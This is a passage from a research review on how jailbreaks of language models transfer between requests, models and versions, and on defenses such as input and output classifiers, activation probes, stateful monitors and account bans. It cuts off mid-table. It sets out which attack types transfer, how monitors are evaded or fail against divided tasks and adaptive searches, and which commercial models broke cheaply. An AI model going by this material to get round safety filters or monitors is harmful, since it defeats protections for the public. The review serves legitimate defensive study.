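To explain the differences, Ball and colleagues used the refusal direction, which earlier research had found inside language models. A model represents a prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations. The refusal direction v is the average activations for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones. Moving a prompt's activations along v makes the model more likely to refuse, and moving them the other way makes it less likely. If a is the activations for the plain request and a′ those for the request with the suffix, two of the measures are

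refusal connectivity = a · v

suffix push = a · v − a′ · v

The first measures how strongly the request alone points towards refusal, and the second measures how far the suffix moves it away from refusal. The third, the orthogonal shift, measures the size of any change perpendicular to v.

Suffix push was the most consistent predictor of success. With the other measures at their averages, a one-standard-deviation increase in suffix push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2 and by about 21 to 37 on the other three models. High refusal connectivity made success less likely on three models, and on Vicuna it was a stronger predictor than suffix push. The orthogonal shift raised the odds of success on two models and lowered them on the other two. Together, the three measures explained 19% to 69% of the variation in success, depending on the model.

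Similarity of meaning between the old and new requests explained less than 5%, so an attacker can't assume that a suffix found for one request will work best on others about the same subject.

These measures are more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it. Computing the push requires running the suffix on the new request and reading the model's activations, which an attacker with black-box access can't do. A large push away from refusal is also nearly the same thing as the model not refusing. Ball and colleagues therefore tested whether the push causes success by changing GCG's objective to reward the push. On Llama 3.2, the best of six versions raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1% of combinations, but two of the six lowered it. The effect is small but in the predicted direction, and choosing the best version after seeing the results exaggerates it.

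### Shared representations

A prompt may transfer between models because the models represent text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from every model. They measured a jailbreak's strength on a source model by its average score over the ten replies, and used its best score to judge its success on a target model.

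To measure similarity, they gave each pair of models the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, and drew a link to each. If G and G′ are the sets of links for two models, the similarity is

|G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

The similarity score equals 1 if the models agree on every link and 0 if they agree on none. When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other, but for dissimilar models it was a good predictor only some of the time.

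This result shows that jailbreaks tend to rank in the same order of effectiveness on similar models. It doesn't show that many jailbreaks transfer between those models, since the order could be the same even if half the jailbreaks worked on one model and only a handful worked on the other.

Angell and colleagues then deliberately made models more similar. They trained a source model on the target's answers to 52,000 harmless requests and on the source's own refusals of harmful ones. In one of three pairs, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the source succeeded more often on the target, as did new suffixes found by gradient search on the retrained source. This supports the suspicion about Vicuna and GPT-3.5, since an attacker can apparently build a better surrogate with only harmless answers from the target. But the training also made the source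 write more like the target, so the experiment doesn't prove that similar representations caused the improvement.

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, found a less consistent relationship between similarity and transfer. Within three families of models, GCG suffixes transferred much better between more similar models, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families, the correlation was −0.34, so more similar pairs had somewhat less transfer. The study used a different measure of similarity from Angell and colleagues and left out some models as outliers, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Models from different families may also differ so much in safety training that similarity matters less.

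AnchorRep, a defense based on this idea, retrains a model so that its representations of harmful prompts move away from those of a second, unchanged model. On 2,000 suffixes made on 20 source models, it cut the success rate against Mistral-7B from 36% to 1.1% and transfer between requests on Mistral from 51% to 1.8%. The training also pushes harmful prompts towards refusal, so these drops can't be credited entirely to the difference in representations.

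Two models with similar representations can still encode the same text as different numbers, so an attack written in one model's numbers has no meaning in another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested attacks made of numbers fed straight into a model in place of words. These worked to varying degrees on the model they were made for, but not on other models that accept lists of numbers of the same length. A text prompt can transfer because each model converts it into its own numbers.

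### Overfitting to one request or model

The usual explanation for failed transfer is overfitting. A gradient search keeps any change that lowers the loss on its source model and requests, whether the change exploits a general weakness or one specific to that model's weights. As the search runs longer, more of its progress may come from model-specific weaknesses.

A suffix taken from the middle of a search can transfer better than the finished one. The most direct evidence is in the 2023 GCG paper. During a search on four open models, success against closed models rose in the first half of the run and then began to fall, although the loss on the open models kept slowly decreasing.

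Searching on several requests or models at once should reduce overfitting, because exploiting a quirk of one doesn't help with the others, but the results are mixed. In the same paper, adding two Guanaco models to the search raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% and on GPT-3.5 from 34.3% to 47.4%, but lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. When Meade and colleagues searched on two Llama 2 models together, two of the three suffixes didn't work on either model.

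Changing the objective may also help a suffix transfer between requests. The opening that GCG optimizes for restates the request, which ties the suffix to that request. *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning* (Wang and Qi, 2025) gave more weight to the parts of the answer that show its format, which vary little by subject. Four suffixes, each learned from a single request, then worked on 76% to 96% of other requests. Wang and Qi selected these four as examples, so the range doesn't describe a typical suffix.

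Ball and colleagues found that suffixes made on Llama 3.2 transferred to Qwen much better than suffixes made on Qwen transferred to Llama 3.2. Overfitting alone could explain this only if searches on Qwen overfit more. A simpler explanation is that Llama 3.2 is harder to attack, so a suffix that works on it is more than strong enough to work on Qwen.

### Later versions and added safeguards

A new version of a model often inherits much from the old one, so a jailbreak may survive the update. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that they had taken a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 that someone had shared on social media and sent it unchanged to the model's successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The new model had refused every plain request in the test, which covered weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but the old jailbreak succeeded on all of them.

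Reusing the prompt took about 15 minutes. Two other attacks took 45 and 150 minutes and did no better, at 99.6% each. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. Because DeepSeek releases the weights, the jailbreak will keep working on people's copies of this version even if the developer fixes the next one.

One pair of versions doesn't show how often jailbreaks survive updates. Developers can train a new model against known attacks, as OpenAI did with attacks from GPT-Red. A model's age is a poor guide to whether its developer has done this. *SoK* describes recent models as much more robust, but in its results the 13 attacks succeeded on an average of 61.8% of requests to Qwen3-235B, from 2025, and 61.9% of those to a Mistral model from 2023.

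Fine-tuned models also inherit weaknesses from the original model. Many companies adapt a publicly available model to their own needs, so an attacker may be able to study the original in full. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that the original's representations of a jailbreak predict whether it will work on an unseen fine-tuned version. For models derived from a Llama 2 chat model, the predictions were right at least about 75% of the time. Such predictions would help an attacker choose which prompts to try first.

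A prompt made for a model without added safeguards has not been tested against them, so it may fail once they are in place. *SoK* measures a safeguard by the share of previous successes it removes, (α − α_d)/α, where α is the attack's success rate without the safeguard and α_d is the rate with it. The classifier LlamaGuard removed anywhere from none to all of the successes, depending on the attack and the model. A short safety reminder in the system prompt removed 62% to 100% of successes on a Llama model but only 0% to 78% on a Mistral model, so defenses may not transfer between models either. The framework lets attacks revise their prompts after seeing the protected system's replies, so a prompt fixed in advance would probably do worse.

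Transfer could also help defenders. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) considers using small models to check prompts before a large model answers. In its example, a jailbreak made for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also gets an unsafe reply from OPT-125m, which is about 560 times smaller. But OPT-125m never had refusal training, so its unsafe reply is weak evidence that the jailbreak transferred.

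### Readable prompts and meaningless strings

Readable prompts seem to transfer more reliably than meaningless strings. The jailbreak that still worked after the DeepSeek update was ordinary text, while the suffixes that Meade and colleagues tested were mostly gibberish.

The comparison in *SoK* partly supports this. *SoK* tested prompts made on four source models against three other models. Prompts that persuade the model in ordinary language (PAP) succeeded on 35.8% of requests, and those from the attacker-model search PAIR on 28.4%. Prompts with random character changes, from Best-of-N, succeeded on 4.1%, and prompts in cipher on 3.7%. There were exceptions in both directions. LLM-Adaptive, which optimizes its prompts on the source model, had the highest rate, 43.4%, and GPTFuzzer, which varies readable templates, reached only 7.8%.

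Any capable model can understand a readable prompt, while a meaningless string may depend on how one model's weights respond to particular tokens. People and attacker models also usually write readable prompts without seeing gradients, so these prompts fit no single model very closely. A fair test of readability's effect would compare readable and unreadable prompts from searches that optimized equally hard on the same source model.

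### Fixed prompts and methods rerun on each target

An attacker who can query the new target can run the search again instead of reusing an old prompt. *SoK* measured both approaches.

| Attack | Rerun on each of ten models | Finished prompts sent to three other models |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66.6% | 32.3% |
| ActorBreaker (several turns) | 61.4% | 30.6% |
| LLM-Adaptive | 57.7% | 43.4% |
| GPTFuzzer | 52.2% | 7.8% |
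| PAIR | 50.2% | 28.4% |
| PAP | 48.6% | 35.8% |
| Best-of-N | 18.1% | 4.1% |

All 13 attacks, including the six not shown, had a higher average when rerun than when their finished prompts were transferred. The two columns cover different target models, so the gap isn't due to transfer alone. But it is very large for GPTFuzzer and Best-of-N, whose prompts lost most of their effectiveness on a new model.

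When models share a kind of weakness but differ in the details, a search procedure that works on one model can work on another even if the prompts it finds do not. Best-of-N, for example, works on many models, although its successful prompts often fail when sent again to the same model. Many of the attacks that an early version of GPT-Red found for one model also failed on others, and the agents in *Claudini* produced a reusable search algorithm rather than a reusable prompt.

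Rerunning a search requires feedback from the new target, while reusing a prompt does not. A defense that blocks transferred prompts may do little against a rerun search. The AnchorRep defense blocked nearly all transferred suffixes, but when Wertheizer and colleagues ran the tree search TAP directly on the defended Llama-3-8B, it still succeeded on 42% of requests, down from 50% before the defense.

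Procedures don't transfer everywhere either. LLM-Adaptive succeeded on more than 90% of requests to six of the ten models and on 5% or less to the other four. *SoK* summarizes such differences with a concentration index,

Σ (α_i / Σ α_j)²

where α_i is the attack's success rate on model i. With ten models, an attack that works equally well on all of them scores 0.10, and one that works on a single model scores 1. LLM-Adaptive scored 0.16, about what an attack would score if it worked equally well on six models and never on the rest. ActorBreaker, at 0.11, was much more even. The index ignores the level of success, so a weak attack can score as well as a strong one.

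Current commercial models differ in the same way. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI's search broke two of four models but found no universal jailbreak for the other two below an estimated cost of $14,000.

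## Whether single and repeated attacks can be detected

Rerunning a search on a new target can take thousands of messages, so a provider is much more likely to notice it than the reuse of a finished prompt, which takes only one message.

### What the provider can see

| Attack | What reaches the provider | What could give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Single-prompt attack | One message | Its wording, the reply, or the model's internal activations |
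| Repeated variations, or a search run on the target | A run of similar messages, most of which fail | The similarity of the messages and the number of blocks |
| Divided task | Several messages that each look harmless | A shared purpose that appears only when the messages are read together |
| Search on a surrogate model | Nothing until the attacker sends the finished prompt | The same as for a single-prompt attack |

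Repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of success but also make the attacker easier to detect. If a filter blocks 99% of an attacker's messages, it will block an average of 99 before one gets through. A stateless monitor keeps no record of these blocks, so they have almost no consequences for the attacker, but a stateful monitor can use them together as evidence of an attack.

### Tests for improbable text

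The suffixes that GCG finds look like gibberish, and in 2023 researchers proposed detecting them by measuring how improbable a message is. The usual measure is perplexity. If a language model gives each of the T tokens in a message a probability p_i, based on the tokens before it, then

perplexity = exp[−(1/T) × Σ log p_i]

Perplexity is 20 if every token has a probability of 1 in 20, and 5,000 if every token has a probability of 1 in 5,000, as might happen in a random string. The filter blocks any message whose perplexity is above a threshold.

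Tests that flag improbable text still work on the attacks they were designed for. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, note that a search aimed only at getting a compliant answer produces highly improbable text that is easy to detect. But a readable prompt written by a person or an attacker model can be as probable as an ordinary message, so a provider also needs filters based on meaning.

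### Input and output classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of filters from Anthropic. One checks the user's message, and the other checks the model's answer as it is generated, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system's successor, reports that the original system refused 0.38% of real traffic and required 23% more computation.

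The successor reads each answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. To save compute, a first stage checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the scores from both stages. Anthropic ran it alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of real queries for refusal.

Anthropic also paid outside testers to attack this system and three earlier ones. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

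| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages, with a probe first | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The new design's clearest improvement is its lower cost. The evidence that it is more secure is weaker. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. Anthropic's newer version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the new design doesn't explain most of the fall from 0.38% to 0.05%.

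In about 1,736 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the paid program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had found a universal jailbreak against Constitutional Classifiers for about $330 and 660,000 queries, on accounts exempt from bans.

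### Probes of internal activations

The first stage of Anthropic's newest system is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. The model computes these anyway, so running a probe takes very little extra compute.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google used the findings to deploy probes in its Gemini products. The table compares the probe the researchers selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to classify the same prompts.

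| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary coding prompt | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Misses a plain harmful request | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Misses a known jailbreak | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Misses an attack spread over several turns | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Misses a request that another model has disguised | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe caught known jailbreaks more often than plain harmful requests, perhaps because a familiar disguise is itself a sign of an attack. New disguises were much harder to catch. Using the language model only for the roughly 8% of prompts where the probe's result was uncertain gave fewer errors than using either alone, although the margins of error are wide. Kramár and colleagues say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defense.

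Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, describe a probe for long sessions in which an AI agent uses tools. The developer, Reflection AI, trained it on about a million labeled passages and set its threshold to flag at most 5% of a difficult set of harmless sessions. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, caught 72.7%. The probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in that test but 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, so a false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without a description of the harmless traffic. On short, isolated requests, Kimi K3 caught slightly fewer harmful ones than the probe (75.5% against 78.7%) but raised about half as many false alarms.

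Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks by an automated red-teaming agent. The probe cut the share of attempts that succeeded without being flagged from 8.27% to 0.56%, a drop of 93%. The number of harmful goals, out of 88, with at least one unflagged success fell less, from 77 to 16, a drop of 79%. Repeated attempts therefore offset part of the probe's protection, as they did with the defenses that Zhang and colleagues tested in *Depth, Not Breadth*. The agent got no feedback from the probe, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

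For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes activation classifiers that can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it, and separate systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations.

Academic researchers have mostly tested their detectors on small, older models. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues' detector tracks how a prompt's activations change from layer to layer. It caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B, with 5% false alarms, and 85% on Vicuna 7B when the attacker knew how it worked. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) made a small Llama model skip the layers where activations most resembled those of known jailbreaks. This blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts but also changed the model's behavior on 6% of harmless prompts, which a public service could hardly accept.

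### What false alarms cost

When harmful messages are rare, even an accurate filter blocks mostly harmless ones. Suppose a filter with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% screens a million harmless messages and 100 harmful ones, and catches 95 of the harmful ones. It also blocks 1,000 harmless messages, so fewer than 9% of the 1,095 messages it blocks are harmful.

A detector with a 5% false alarm rate would block 50,000 of a million harmless messages. Constitutional Classifiers++ would block at most about 500, because its 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals.

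False alarms also add up over a session. If each message has a 0.1% chance of a false block, a harmless session of 200 messages has an 18% chance of at least one false block. Alfano and colleagues therefore set their threshold by the share of harmless sessions flagged rather than the share of harmless passages flagged.

False alarms affect some users much more than others. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues give the example of a shop owner who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Security professionals ask such questions every day. Kramár and colleagues set their threshold by giving a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack and 25 times the weight of a false alarm on a security question. Another provider could reasonably choose different weights and would get different detection rates from the same probe.

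### How a stateful monitor works

To decide on message x_t, a stateful monitor also uses a record S of earlier messages, which it updates each time:

decision = C(x_t, S_(t−1)), then S_t = U(S_(t−1), x_t)

Here C is the rule for deciding and U is the rule for updating the record. In November 2026, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a monitor of this kind against automated searches. It handles each message in five steps:

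1. A language model judges the message alone, as a stateless filter would.
2. Another model converts the message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The monitor adds the message to the most similar group of earlier messages, or starts a new group if none is similar enough.
4. Once a group contains five different messages, a second language model reads up to eight of them together, starting with any that step 1 blocked, and decides whether the group as a whole looks like an attack.
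5. If it does, the monitor rejects every later message that falls into that group. If not, the second model checks the group again after it has roughly doubled in size.

The monitor lets a message through only if it passes step 1 and doesn't belong to a blocked group. Reviews become less frequent as a group grows, so even a very large group needs few of them.

The researchers tested the attacks on 35 harmful requests from HarmBench. Against step 1 alone, the UK AI Security Institute's search succeeded on 77% of the requests, and a version of PAIR, which uses an attacker model to search for prompts, succeeded on 80%. Against the full monitor, these rates fell to 0% and 9%, and the monitor also stopped Best-of-N.

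The monitor defeats both searches by removing their only feedback, which is whether the filter allowed or blocked each message. Once the monitor has blocked their group, every message is blocked, so the results no longer show which prompts work better. In a separate test on ten easier requests, the monitor flagged the Institute's attack within its first five messages each time.

Attackers who adapted to the monitor regained high success, up to 100%, and could also make it block more harmless messages.

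Even without such an attack, the monitor blocked 3.5% of harmless messages, ten times the stateless filter's 0.35%. Many ordinary users send similar requests, and one wrong verdict on a group of similar requests blocks everyone who later asks something close to them. A provider could send flagged groups to a person for review instead of blocking them automatically, but the attacker would keep getting feedback for the search during the review.

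These results come from a monitor that the researchers built from general-purpose language models, not from a deployed product. An attack counted as successful if a harmful request got past the filter, whether or not a model would have answered it. The tests of attack success included no harmless traffic, so they don't show how well the monitor distinguishes attacks from it.

### Monitors for divided tasks

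The pieces of a divided task may have little in common except their purpose, so grouping similar messages is less reliable. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, designed the monitor that Sabolić and colleagues adapted for this harder case. The original monitor gives every request a suspicion score and groups related requests from different accounts. Several moderately suspicious requests in one group can then trigger a review, even if none would alone.

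A stateful monitor was tested on simulated traffic containing cyberattacks divided among accounts. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 65.8% of the attacks and wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor with the same false-alarm rate caught 55%. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the stateful monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 2.4% to 3.1%. The standard monitor caught 75%, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%.

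An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, so the attacker may already have received useful answers. The monitor also raises many false alarms. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it would refuse 400 harmless conversations for every 272 harmful ones in the traffic. If real traffic had 10,000 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the same false alarm rate would mean refusing 40,000 harmless conversations for every 272 harmful ones. Brown and colleagues also report that the monitor's advantage over the standard monitor shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

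A monitor can sometimes interrupt a divided task without working out its final goal. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that an agent working through such a task typically takes smaller harmful actions first, such as accessing login details. A monitor that catches these can interrupt the task several steps before the end.

Brown and colleagues then had six people attack the monitor for two months, with full knowledge of how it worked. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers reused variants of the same prompt in different sessions and accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. Within one conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then leveled off.

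This weakens the advantage of reusing a finished prompt, because each use adds another similar message to the provider's records. A jailbreak that hundreds of people copy from a website should therefore be easier to find than one its discoverer uses once.

Another monitor uses no account data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, trained one model to place the pieces of a harmful task close together even when they concern different subjects. A second, unchanged model keeps the system from flagging people who merely share a topic with an attacker. The system detected more than 76% of harmful goals and falsely flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. The test used new goals, but the same software divided the tasks for both training and testing, so attacks divided in another way might be harder to detect.

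### When accounts can't be linked

Some of the same researchers later set a harder test in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They collected 91 tasks that models refuse, along with 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work that those tasks need. None of the ten monitors they tested, including an adapted TwinGate, could stop the attacks while refusing at most 1% of these harmless requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones. On kinds of task that the monitors hadn't seen before, the attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time on the first attempt and always by the second.

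They also prove that some of this failure is unavoidable. Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a task. The accounts may belong to one attacker or to three strangers. If the provider can't link the accounts, its record of requests is identical in both cases, so no monitor that relies on that record can distinguish the two cases.

The monitor must then refuse the attacker's requests about as often as the matching harmless ones. If it can refuse at most 1% of harmless requests, an attacker who splits a task into four pieces gets all four answered on the first try with a probability of about 0.99⁴, or 96%. Retrying refused requests raises this towards 100%.

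A useful defense is possible in one case, when harmless requests come from long-standing accounts and attacks come from new ones, because an account's newness is then evidence of an attack. But this defense works only against an attacker who follows a fixed plan and doesn't retry, and it fails if many harmless users are new too.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues conclude that providers need information or controls beyond the requests themselves. Their suggestions include reliable ways to link identities, a cost for opening new accounts, and control over how people use the answers.

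### Account bans

Banning accounts makes repeated failure expensive. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), which describes the UK AI Security Institute's attack, reports that the search triggers many flags. The Institute expects that repeated flags would get a standard account banned. Suppose a provider blocked half of the 660,000 queries and banned each account after ten blocks. The search would use up 33,000 accounts. Even at $1 each, they would cost $33,000, a hundred times the $330 the attack cost. The price and difficulty of opening accounts may therefore deter more attackers than the price of computing.

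Bans also make false alarms more harmful. Kramár and colleagues measured a 6.71% false-alarm rate on harmless security questions. At that rate, a professional who asked 100 such questions would have about a 97% chance of at least three false alarms, if the errors were independent. A rule that bans people after three flags would therefore remove nearly all such users. Human review before a ban would help, as would a higher limit for verified professionals, but both take staff time.

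### Privacy and traffic at other providers

Stateful monitoring requires the provider to keep records of what people ask and compare them across users, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Sabolić and colleagues' monitor stores up to 256 messages per group. They also tested a design based on Clio, an Anthropic system for studying how people use its models, in which the final judge reads short summaries instead of the original messages. The judge sees less of each person's text, but another model still has to read every message to write the summaries.

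Linking accounts to real people would help detection most, but it would also exclude people who can't or won't identify themselves. TwinGate doesn't use account data, but it still has to keep a record of everyone's earlier requests. How long a provider keeps such records also limits what it can detect, since a monitor can't connect a new message to a deleted one.

Each provider sees only its own traffic, so if an attacker divides a task between two companies' models, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, neither company has a record of the whole task. Companies could share data about suspicious requests, but that would expose users' messages to more companies. Shared records would still omit any steps the attacker runs privately on a downloaded model.

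## Tests and misuse of deployed systems

Outsiders rarely see a provider's traffic, but they can buy access to its product and attack the model together with the filters around it. Such a test shows what an attacker would have faced at the time. It doesn't always show which safeguard stopped an attack, and the provider can change its safeguards at any time.

### FAR.AI's test of four products

In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI tested flagship models from four companies with attacks built from 67 techniques. These include 23 ways of carrying a harmful request, 21 additions that strengthen a prompt, 17 ways to change its form and six follow-up messages. Each attack combines one carrier with any number of additions, at most one change of form and sometimes a follow-up.

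A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The test had 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

The researchers worked in three rounds because trying every combination on every request would have cost too much. They first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it failed on more than half. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests under the same rule, and then on all 72. A combination that works on 75% of requests passes the first round about 97% of the time, so this method misses few universal jailbreaks. The first round still takes 240,000 attempts for four models.

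| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Average spending per jailbreak found at random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | none found | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | none found | 0 |

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A company's newer models aren't always safer, though. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

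### Biology and the filters

The researchers also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without any attack. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none, so the jailbreaks did make a difference.

These plain requests also show where each provider filters messages before they reach the model. The table compares this filtering with FAR.AI's estimate of the cost of finding one universal jailbreak in each domain by random search.

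| Domain | Grok 4.5: plain requests blocked | Grok 4.5: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: plain requests blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 |
| Biological | 82% | over $14,200 | 99% | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 |
| Cyberattacks | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 |

Biology is the only domain in which both providers blocked most plain requests, and the only one in which random search found no universal jailbreak for either. This suggests that even the two weaker products have a working filter, and that their developers apply it to one kind of harm. Defenses other than a filter in front of the model can also be effective. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked only about 1% of plain chemical requests before they reached the model, but it still had no universal jailbreak for chemistry.

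The automated judge may also have made biology look safer than it was. It missed a third of the real successes there, so a prompt that worked on every biology request could score about 67% and fall short of the threshold. But the judge also missed 27% of the real successes for explosives, and random search still found universal jailbreaks for explosives on both models, so the judge's errors probably don't fully explain the biology result.

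Fable 5's filters blocked every plain request in all five domains. The test requests were all harmful, so this doesn't show how many legitimate questions the filters would block. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The index also tests whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques.

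### The $14,200 lower bound

A search that finds nothing can't give a price, but it can give a limit. Suppose a share q of all the possible combinations are universal jailbreaks for some model. The chance that 1,000 random draws include none of them is

(1 − q)^1000 ≈ e^(−1000q)

This chance is 5% when q is about 0.3%. After 1,000 failures, FAR.AI can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 3 combinations in 1,000 work. An attacker who draws at random would need at least 333 draws on average to find one. FAR.AI's estimate implies that each combination costs about $43 to test, so 333 draws would cost about $14,200.

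The bound depends more on how many combinations FAR.AI tried than on how strong the model is. Ten times as many failures would have raised it about tenfold. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, so the figure can't be used to rank these models. The bound also applies to the average cost, and a lucky attacker would pay less. If q were 0.3%, an attacker would have a 26% chance of success within the first 100 draws, which would cost about $4,300.

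FAR.AI bases its headline claim, that the cost of breaking these models varies more than a hundredfold, on a comparison of this bound with the $58 for Grok 4.5. But the $58 is total spending divided by all 63 jailbreaks, while the bound estimates what an attacker pays to find one. By the second method, Grok 4.5 costs $102 to $206 to jailbreak in the domains where it broke, so the gap is still large, at least 69-fold to 139-fold, but smaller than in FAR.AI's comparison.

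The launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, describes an attack on Grok, developed for $58, that drew out harmful information in every domain tested. The attack can't have been universal in all five domains, because the technical report lists no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for biology by either method.

### Random and expert choices

About 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains, while most of the random jailbreaks worked in only one.

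The expert's skill helped mainly by excluding techniques that do nothing or make a prompt worse, many of which appeared in the random combinations. The expert relied on a small set of techniques that raise the success rate, so the 385 jailbreaks for Grok share many techniques. Fixing a few weaknesses might therefore stop many of them.

Timm and colleagues compared the two methods' average success rates in each of the five domains on Grok and Gemini. The rank correlation across the ten combinations was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. They conclude that the expert sharpened attacks on weak points that random search had already exposed. If so, a developer can use a cheap random test to find where a model is weakest, even though the test greatly understates how vulnerable the model is to an expert.

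The correlation covers only two models. Both methods also drew on the same 67 techniques, spread evenly over the same 23 carriers, so some agreement was to be expected. That agreement doesn't show that an attacker with different techniques would find the same weak points. The expert figures come from one person, who didn't tailor the combinations to any particular model or domain.

### Searches that FAR.AI left out

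FAR.AI excluded every method that queries the target repeatedly and adapts to its replies because, according to Timm and colleagues, such a search costs too much to repeat over so many requests and combinations. They acknowledge that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The exclusion therefore matters most for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with clean results.

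For the same reason, the $14,200 bound doesn't apply to an attacker who uses feedback. The UK AI Security Institute's automated search broke an earlier set of Anthropic's filters for about $330, although the search used accounts exempt from bans.

FAR.AI fairly describes its test as a minimal standard. A model that fails can be broken with known techniques that other companies already defend against, and one that passes has resisted one large sample of them.

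### The AI4I study of Claude models

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, first released in June 2026, Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) used searches that do use feedback to attack the Claude models Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and later added Fable 5.1. The table compares the tree search TAP with the single persuasive rewrite, which uses no feedback, on the same 7,826 harmful requests.

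| Model | TAP | One rewrite | Prompts that got any reply | TAP, replies only | One rewrite, replies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
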